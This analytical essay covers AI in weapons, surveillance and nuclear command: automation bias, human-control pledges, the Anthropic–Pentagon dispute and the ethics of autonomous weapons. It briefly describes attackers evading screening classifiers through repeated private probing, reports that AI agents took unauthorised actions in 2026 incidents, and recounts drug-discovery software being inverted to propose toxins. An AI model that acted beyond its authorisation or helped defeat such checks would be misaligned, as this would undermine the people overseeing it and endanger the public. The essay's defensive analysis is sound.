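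### A program given the opposite goal

In 2021, a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited an American drug-discovery company to speak about how its technology could be misused. The company's software proposed new molecules as medicines and avoided those it predicted would be toxic. For a thought experiment, the researchers set it to select for toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) report in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that in under six hours the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. The list included known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

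Nobody made any of the new molecules, so the predictions could be wrong, and many of the compounds might be impossible to make or too unstable to use. An attacker would still have needed ingredients, equipment and skill, as the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground found. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the software can do than of the danger of an attack. A program must recognise poisons to avoid them, so a company can't remove that ability without making its medicines less safe.

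The problem extends to general-purpose models. Allison and Herzog argue that even a model sold for spreadsheets or drug discovery gains some skill relevant to designing a bomb. If so, a user only has to ask it a different question and doesn't need to reverse the tool.

With nuclear weapons, even a protective goal may cause harm. Kurzweil asks how much discretion an AI should have if people authorise it to "stop an incoming nuclear attack". The surest way to stop a missile is usually to destroy it before launch. An AI that could work out how to do that could also plan a first strike, and a government that gave it this instruction in good faith might not see when defence had become attack.

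### Tests that reveal gaps

In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The public needed to know how badly screening worked, and the government replaced the head of the screening agency. Anyone planning an attack also learned how badly it worked. But the reports gave the failure rate and not the investigators' methods, which is a sensible limit in most cases.

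AI makes the line harder to hold because an attacker with a copy of a defensive program can run the tests at home. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of disguised attempts. An attacker with one live try has a 5% chance of getting past it. With 60 private tries that fail independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one disguise that works is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%$$

A screening program with a low miss rate protects much less once attackers can practise against it. Companies can limit such practice by keeping the program on their own computers and watching for customers who submit many near-misses. The scientists who found thousands of AI-designed proteins that DNA screening missed took a similar precaution by making researchers apply for access to the most sensitive data.

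Geist and Lohn describe a more alarming possibility for missile warning, in which a state discovers a pattern of launches that its rival's AI would classify as harmless and concludes that it could strike without warning. It wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the AI to find such a pattern. The same weakness could also calm a crisis. If Russia were sure that it could fool the American software tracking its launchers, it would have less reason to keep missiles ready to fire. Some of the AI researchers at the workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper expected machine learning to remain easy to fool. If they are right, a government should trust neither its AI warning system nor its ability to find every enemy launcher.

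### From terrorists to patients and worshippers

Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, had for years collected location data from almost every phone in the country to find terrorists. In March 2020 the government let the agency use the data to trace people who had been near someone with covid. It was an emergency and the purpose was compassionate, but the results were poor. Israel's state auditor reported that about 3.5% of the contacts the system flagged were infected, compared with about 24% of those human interviewers identified. The High Court first required the government to pass a law authorizing the tracking, and in 2021 it restricted the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with interviewers.

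During clashes in Jerusalem in May 2021, Shin Bet used phone tracking to send texts telling people that it had identified them as taking part in violence at the al-Aqsa mosque and would hold them accountable. Some recipients said they had only prayed, worked or lived nearby. The authorities defended the tracking but conceded that some messages had gone to the wrong people.

Neither purpose required a new system, because the phone data already covered nearly everyone and only the query had to change. Once a government has such a database, each new use takes little extra work and can sound reasonable by itself, while the objection to the database as a whole seems like part of an earlier debate. A list of named suspects is much harder to put to new uses because it contains nothing about most people.

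A government can also keep a tool's stated purpose but widen what that purpose covers. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined a police app in Xinjiang, where China justifies mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims as counter-terrorism. The app prompted officers to investigate people for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, although officially the police were still looking for terrorists.

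### Favouring defence and restricting access

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a rule for telling them apart. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, governments should restrict it. The rule doesn't cover technologies that favour attackers but can cause only local harm.

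They think AI often favours the attacker in biology and in attacks on power grids and water systems. A virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and operators of old equipment may take years to repair a known software flaw. This is plausible, but the claim works better for individual tools than for a field as broad as "AI in biology". A faster vaccine factory helps an attacker very little, while a program that redesigns toxins might help a great deal.

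The distinction between defensive and offensive tools works badly for nuclear weapons, because whether a tool is defensive depends on what else its owner has. Interceptors look much less defensive in a country that can find most enemy launchers than in one that can find none. Hendrycks and his coauthors use the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s to show that building a reliable shield was impossible. They also warn that merely pursuing a decisive weapon may tempt rivals to act before it is ready, noting that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

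Simple arithmetic supports restricting access. If one user in ten million would use a tool to attempt mass murder, giving it to 100 million people would produce ten attempts on average. Giving it to 1,000 people chosen at random would produce an attempt in only about one case in 10,000, and checking the users should lower that further. Kurzweil nevertheless wants the powers of AI to be broadly distributed so that they reflect the values of humanity as a whole. His argument supports distributing ordinary AI widely, since a monopoly has its own dangers, but it only weakly supports handing out the few abilities that could start an epidemic.

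Restricting access to a tool does not reduce the danger from those authorised to use it. Only a few governments could ever track another country's launchers, and those governments also have the missiles to attack them. The danger from Shin Bet's phone data likewise comes from the agency authorised to use it.

### Sharing tools and blurring data

Geist and Lohn raise the possibility of giving a rival the AI that advises a government's leaders on escalation, so that the rival can see what would provoke a response. The rival might then act just short of that point or learn to deceive the program. They answer that a government should design such a program to remain safe even if an enemy steals it, in which case sharing it would give away less than it seems to.

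A partial precedent dates from around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. Russian officers and Americans watched American missile-warning data together at a centre in Colorado. The two governments agreed that year to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Sharing early-warning tools makes sense because both sides gain when either avoids a false alarm. Sharing tools that track missile launchers would be a mistake, since it would give each side a reason to fire first.

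Another possibility is to make data good enough for counting but too old for targeting. Suppose a launcher can drive at speed *v* and its position is *t* hours old when the weapon arrives. It could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. If each weapon destroys everything within a radius *R*, the attacker needs at least

$$\left(\frac{vt}{R}\right)^2$$

weapons to cover the circle. At 40 kilometres an hour and a radius of 5 kilometres, that is 16 weapons after half an hour and 576 after three hours of driving. Roads would reduce these numbers, since a launcher can't go everywhere. Even so, a day's delay would make a picture nearly useless for hitting a moving launcher and hardly affect a treaty count. It would not protect silos or garrisons, which stay where they are.

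The neutron detector that Fujimoto and Benz describe applied the same principle to radiation. It let inspectors identify the type of missile in front of them but learn little else. Blurring works well for information that one country gives another, but it can't be applied to what a country's own spy satellites collect. It would therefore limit how much a treaty adds to the danger without removing the existing danger.

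Geist and Lohn suggest limiting the weapons. An attacker needs missiles close to the launchers it is targeting, so rivals could agree to keep such missiles outside a certain distance and check compliance, since a missile battery is much easier to inspect than software.

### Which uses are easiest to turn

Four questions help compare the proposed uses. Does the output show where to find a weapon or a person? Would reversing the tool's goal produce something dangerous? Could an attacker practise against the tool in private? Could the owner point it at new people without anyone else's permission? The table ranks the uses from hardest to easiest to turn to harm, based mainly on how much someone would have to change.

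| Use | What someone would have to change | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for evidence that a missile alarm is false, signing crisis messages | A great deal, since neither locates a target or helps to make a weapon | Mainly an attacker able to forge the evidence or steal a key |
| Telling explosions from earthquakes, detecting outbreaks | The sensors or where they are, for example by testing the sewage of one building | The owner, usually visibly |
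| Screening DNA orders and chatbot questions | Nothing in the tool, but an attacker must find a gap | Anyone who can test it many times |
| Predicting toxicity, persuading people, predicting an opponent's replies | One goal or instruction | Anyone with an unrestricted copy |
| Finding suspects in population-wide data | The list of people or the definition of a suspect | The owner, often secretly |
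| Tracking mobile launchers | Nothing, because a fresh position already serves as a target | A state with weapons in range |

This order reflects how easily each tool can be turned to attack, and it would change if it also considered how many people could do the harm. Very few states could attack another's launchers, while millions of people can run a chatbot. Developers of persuasion software therefore have more potential abusers to worry about than builders of tracking satellites, but the satellite builders must expect a nuclear-armed rival to assume the satellites are meant for an attack.

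## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

Restricting a tool to authorised users leaves open how much they should delegate to it. Most governments with nuclear weapons have promised to keep humans in control of them. But they could keep that promise and still leave the human little to decide, because software could choose the evidence on which a president bases a launch order.

### When a machine selects the facts

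An early example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s and Western writers call the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders, who could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the military command, it gave a few duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. By most accounts these officers still had to make the decision, so a human was in the loop, but almost everything they knew about the outside world would have come from the system that gave them that authority.

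Software that only selects reports can have a similar effect. Suppose Arden, the imaginary country whose patrol ship sank in a disputed strait, has 4,000 intelligence reports on its rival Breck's missile launchers. Of these, 3,400 suggest that Breck moved the launchers to protect them, and 600 suggest that it is preparing to fire. A program ranks the reports by urgency and shows an officer the top 20, all of which come from the 600. The officer could read every one carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. In a random sample of 20, about 17 would suggest that Breck moved the launchers to protect them.

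A person therefore improves the decision only if they know or find out something that the machine's analysis left out. Petrov could draw on his beliefs about how a government would start a nuclear war. Arden's officer could ask what the program had omitted, but would need time to look and some reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. They overlook problems that the machine fails to report, and they follow its bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

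Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Airline pilots made a similar mistake in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, shutting down an engine after a false fire warning although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Some later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

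*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some participants then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

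These results suggest that a short course on AI might make an officer rely on it more without making the officer any better at spotting its mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew and did not train anyone, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel higher by using a simulated drone strike. Participants looked briefly at images, identified people as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. They had already decided before the robot responded, so asking people to judge first is not enough protection.

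Large language models can have the same effect on trained professionals. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave a model's diagnostic suggestions for written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had 20 hours of training in AI. The researchers put deliberate errors in some of the suggestions shown to half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone, but those shown the errors missed many of them.

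Most of the evidence on military officers comes from surveys. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed his colleagues and found them fairly wary of AI and more willing to trust it when humans oversee it closely. That is encouraging, but it is much easier to support human oversight in a survey than to overrule a machine during an apparent attack.

The alarm formula shows how much automation bias can matter. Suppose a person accepts a share *a* of the machine's alarms without judging them. When the person does make a judgment, it confirms a share *s* of real alarms and a share *f* of false ones. The human check then multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by

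$$\frac{a+(1-a)s}{a+(1-a)f}$$

The table assumes a very good judge, with *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%.

| Share of alarms the person accepts without judging | Factor by which the check improves the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

Even if the person defers only one time in ten, the check loses about two-thirds of its value. A person who nearly always defers adds almost nothing, though an organisation chart would show a human in the loop however often that person defers.

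### What real control requires

*AI and Nuclear Command*, an article in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's journal, argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These safeguards would have to give the human decision-maker time, independent information, suitable training and the authority to refuse, and produce records that others can examine.

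Human control requires time before a crisis as well as during one. In a speech published as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that speed may endanger human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. In peacetime, officers can take several months to check a target list or a set of options, so a short missile flight time does not justify letting software prepare them without human review.

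Information is independent only if it reaches the person by a route that the same error can't affect. Arden's officer could look at a random sample of the reports the program rejected, or ask a second team to assess the raw reports without seeing the program's conclusion. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, raises the danger of failures that build on one another. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. If ten programs each pass correct information to the next 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the last receives an uncorrupted picture only about 90% of the time:

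$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$$

Authority to refuse orders is awkward in a nuclear force because deterrence depends on crews carrying out valid ones. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Warning officers and advisers, by contrast, have to assess evidence and can reject a machine's assessment without disobeying an order. Rules should protect those who do so, even when the machine turns out to be right.

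The machine must also be unable to act without permission. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) took actions they were not authorised to take in several incidents. A written rule that a person must approve an action is therefore weaker than a physical or cryptographic lock that the software cannot open.

Training should include practice with wrong advice. Airports test their X-ray operators in a similar way, using software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag. Military exercises could include false recommendations, to measure how often officers accept them. The officers would have to know that this might happen, but not when. Planting false alarms in live warning systems would be reckless, as the training tape of 1979 showed.

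Records should preserve what the machine displayed, what it left out, what the person decided and how long they took. The rate at which officers disagreed with the machine isn't enough, because if they approved 99% of its recommendations, it might have been right that often or they might have stopped checking. The planted errors help to distinguish the two. In Mosier's study, pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the computer against other instruments, which offers some support for keeping records. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so telling officers that someone will read the log may not help much.

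Kimball proposes in Arms Control Today that governments report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. An auditor could check all five conditions inside one country without a treaty, though no government seems eager to allow such an audit.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects official promises up to mid-2026. The table lists the main ones in order, with three later additions: the UN resolution, the understanding between Trump and Xi, and a recent Indian statement. The first two need more explanation.

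| Date | Who | Words used | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Whether leaders control a decision if AI supplies the evidence |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are "critical" |
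| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and the choice of targets |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications | What oversight requires |
| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | What information those humans would have |
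| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | "Major" and "involved" |

The most important word in the Western promise of August 2022 is "informing", which General Cotton also used and which, taken literally, covers warning and advice. The Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review two months later, and the Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence act for 2025, which calls for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A system in which AI produced the warning, the options and the recommendation could satisfy that wording as long as a person carried out the order.

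The statement by Biden and Xi is also narrower than the Western promise, but it was the first on this subject between the United States and a nuclear rival. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording, so both governments at least published the same commitment. A Chinese policy paper in November 2025 added that humans must take "ultimate responsibility". But responsibility is a weak substitute for control, since a leader can be responsible for a mistake they had no fair chance to avoid.

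Russia says that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In 2024, it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. Russia wants no new rules, so the objection serves its interests, but it's true that the phrase has no legal definition. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had not agreed on any definitions or limits and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

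An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. This is largely right, since none of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 involved a computer with the authority to fire. Promises to keep AI from taking control would still make it embarrassing for a government to announce a fully automatic successor to Perimeter, and they give officers who oppose such a system something to cite.

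### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They may withhold details for national security reasons, and the Assembly cannot enforce the resolution.

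The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour of the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Britain and France did so even though the resolution approvingly quotes their own promise. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, and that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

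They may have opposed the resolution for reasons other than wanting machines to launch missiles. It begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the "only absolute" guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence have long resisted. It also demands human control over the whole command network, while most national promises concern decisions on nuclear use. These reasons are plausible, but they are inferences from the text.

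The US delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI in general risked creating "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Washington had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, so the change probably reflects the new administration's dislike of international rules on AI more than any new nuclear policy. However, the objection is only indirect evidence about the nuclear vote.

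The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's autumn 2026 session. In a committee debate that October, India acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. At a UN conference in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

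### The Shenzhen summit

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint "peace declaration", which repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither The Korea Times nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports any mention of AI in the declaration. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

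Separately, Trump and Xi discussed AI. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was more specific on television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

Describing the agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first description would require a person to take part when a warship's defensive gun fires at an incoming missile, which some guns already do automatically. Under the second, a president could approve a war and let software choose every target. A nuclear launch would surely count as major, but Bessent did not mention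 nuclear weapons, so his remarks are less specific about them than the 2024 statement.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The arrangement may prove useful if officials from both countries now define its terms. Until they do, it is mainly a sign that the two presidents find the principle acceptable.

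### Whether anyone could check

Promises about software are much harder to verify than promises about missiles. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it can't show whether a program could launch the missile without the approval of the officer inside. A technician could also change the software an hour after an inspection. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists the difficulty of verifying international agreements as one of five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons.

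Governments have good reasons not to show one another their warning systems' software, since a rival who understood it could look for ways to deceive or disable the systems. They could more safely demonstrate a lock that needs two people to turn keys by hand. Inspectors would learn that a particular launcher had such a lock on the day they visited, but nothing about where the president's information came from. It is therefore easiest to check how an order is carried out, while automation bias mostly affects the information behind the order.

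Self-interest partly makes up for this. No leader wants to lose control of their country's nuclear weapons, so secretly handing the launch decision to a machine would bring few benefits and enormous danger. Leaders are more tempted to let AI speed up warning and planning, because each step seems helpful and a human still gives the final order. This makes national audits more valuable, since the government paying for them would also suffer from a mistake.

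### Autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

Governments have also struggled to agree on rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. UN talks on these weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the regulations would be legally binding. American military policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban these weapons.

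That gap helped cause a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, whose Claude models the department used. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

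The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides' stated positions on what the military should do therefore differed little. Their dispute was over who should have the power to forbid such uses and whether existing law was strict enough.

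The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that night. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The second condition may allow more than Anthropic's exception would have, because a person can be responsible for the use of force without approving each attack.

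Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

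The department has a good argument that an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, should set the rules for its armed forces. But a supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, and the government can look for another supplier. Even if Anthropic won every case, its exceptions would protect people only if someone could detect violations. Anthropic mostly cannot see the contents of the classified networks where Claude runs, so it would depend largely on the department to report its own breaches.

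## The ethics of leaving such decisions to machines

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI isn't reliable enough to control them. That objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer innocent people.

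### Machines without fear or revenge

Arkin's evidence is mostly about how badly people behave in war. He cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, whereas a robot would not feel anger or want to avenge dead friends.

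It also needn't fear for its own life, which is probably the best of Arkin's reasons. Suppose a soldier sees someone who may be an enemy about to shoot. Let *p* be the probability that it is an enemy, and let *k* be the loss from holding fire against a real one, measured in innocent lives. Holding fire costs *pk* on average, while shooting costs 1 − *p* (leaving out the value of the enemy's life). Shooting therefore does less harm only if

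$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

A soldier who would certainly die, and who values their own life as much as an innocent person's, has *k* = 1 and should shoot once *p* exceeds 50%. If only a robot would be lost, and its owner values it at a twentieth of a life, *p* must exceed about 95%. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties*, Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.

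But a remote-controlled robot can wait too, so an army could have this advantage and still leave the decision to a person. Arkin replies that people have also abused remotely operated drones, and that killing from a great distance can dull a person's awareness that the dead are human.

Arkin's best example of human error is from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Investigators found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

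Removing emotion would do less to prevent killings that somebody orders. Several of the reasons Arkin lists for why armed groups kill civilians, such as punishing a population or eliminating future fighters, are more often matters of policy than emotion. A robot wouldn't invent such a policy but might carry it out perfectly. A person may intervene, as an American helicopter pilot did at My Lai in 1968 when he landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and got some of the villagers out. Arkin wants robots that refuse unlawful orders, but someone who can give such an order may also be able to replace the software.

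Nobody has shown that robots would do better overall than human soldiers. The Iraq survey measured attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, and there is no comparable figure for robots. Arkin himself lists distinguishing fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, he would consider the machines a success if they made fewer mistakes than people. He also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report the soldiers' crimes. This could help even if robots never pass that test, because an unarmed robot with a camera could do it.

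### Automatic retaliation as a reason to wait

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders were dead, suggests a different argument for delegation. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson says its builders meant it to restrain their own side. A Soviet leader who saw an alarm might have ten minutes before the missiles landed to decide whether to fire. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait to see whether the alarm was real, because someone would retaliate even if Moscow was destroyed. Thompson thinks the system made the world safer overall.

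Perimeter's secrecy fits this account, since a hidden system can't deter an enemy but can reassure its owner. Thompson also mentions the Soviet habit of secrecy and the fear of sabotage, either of which could explain why it was hidden. The timing fits too, since the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter within two years of Petrov's false alarm, according to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book.

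In the earlier example, a serious false alarm every ten years created a yearly risk of accidental war of one in 10,000. If guaranteed retaliation makes the leader half as likely to act, it lowers that risk by one in 20,000. The guarantee is worth having only if the system's own yearly chance of causing a mistaken launch is smaller than that. After *n* years without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing from experience that the system is safe enough would take about 60,000 years.

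Submarines can provide much of the same reassurance. Britain's prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019) suggests that the United States could do the same. The letter also delegates the decision, but to a person who can look for other evidence, such as whether anyone is still broadcasting.

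O'Brien was replying to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), in which Lowther and McGiffin call for automation for almost the opposite reason. They think new missiles could leave a president with at most six minutes to respond. Under their proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack, and AI would then detect the attack, pick the response and direct it. They say this would go beyond Perimeter because the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

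That difference matters more than whether either system counts as AI. Perimeter could fire only if its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The system that Lowther and McGiffin describe could fire on a warning alone, so a false alarm like the one caused by a training tape in 1979 might set it off. Such a system would spare the president a rushed decision without giving anyone more time to find out whether the attack was real.

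O'Brien also doubts that time has become so short. Russia's new gliding warhead is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long route, so it gives leaders more warning, though they would know less about where it would land. Soviet submarines could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles during the Cold War. Lowther and McGiffin mention an AI that mastered the board game Go, but a Go program always has the exact position of every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would feed the program false data and destroy its sensors.

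Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI has many failures and say their main concern is the lack of time rather than any one solution. They discuss a stronger second-strike force as an alternative, but object that it would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. However, an automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming warheads either.

### Who answers for a mistake

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, but that neither the programmer nor the commander is fully to blame for an autonomous robot's choice, and that punishing the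 robot makes no sense.

The best reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. A commander who uses a weapon known to hit the wrong target once in 200 attacks has accepted those mistakes, much as commanders do when they use artillery. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that regulators could set a tolerable failure rate, as they do for other products. The people who approved or built a weapon would have to answer for it if it exceeded that rate. A commander would be at fault for using a weapon in a new kind of battle where nobody knew its failure rate.

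Such rules mostly close the accountability gap on paper. Governments might not enforce them, but they don't reliably enforce the existing rules either. The United States paid compensation for the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down but punished nobody. Human control therefore doesn't guarantee accountability. And if machines did kill half as many innocent people as humans do, being able to blame someone would be a poor reason to accept the additional deaths under human control.

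Responsibility also matters before anyone acts, because people who will have to live with a decision may hesitate to make it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped to build Perimeter, praised it for removing this burden. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. That may calm a leader who is afraid of reacting too late. It could also make a launch easier, since each person involved can think that someone or something else decided. Courts are unlikely to hold anyone to account after a nuclear war, so responsibility is useful mainly because it makes people hesitate beforehand.

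### Dignity and mercy

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argue that a person should consider any decision to kill and be able to justify it. In their view, a machine that matches sensor readings to a target description can't understand what a life is worth, so it treats its victim as an object, however accurate it is.

But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims as individuals either, and a landmine can't consider anyone. A soldier who kills out of hatred may think about the victim a great deal. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and Respect* concludes that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

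The argument from dignity probably couldn't outweigh a large difference in deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill ten innocent villagers and machines would kill five. The villagers, not knowing which of them would die, would probably choose the machines, and it would be strange to overrule them for the sake of their own dignity. If the difference were small or uncertain, as it is now, their choice would be less obvious, and the argument could reasonably decide the matter. It hardly applies to nuclear weapons, because their victims can't be treated as individuals whether a person or a machine launches them.

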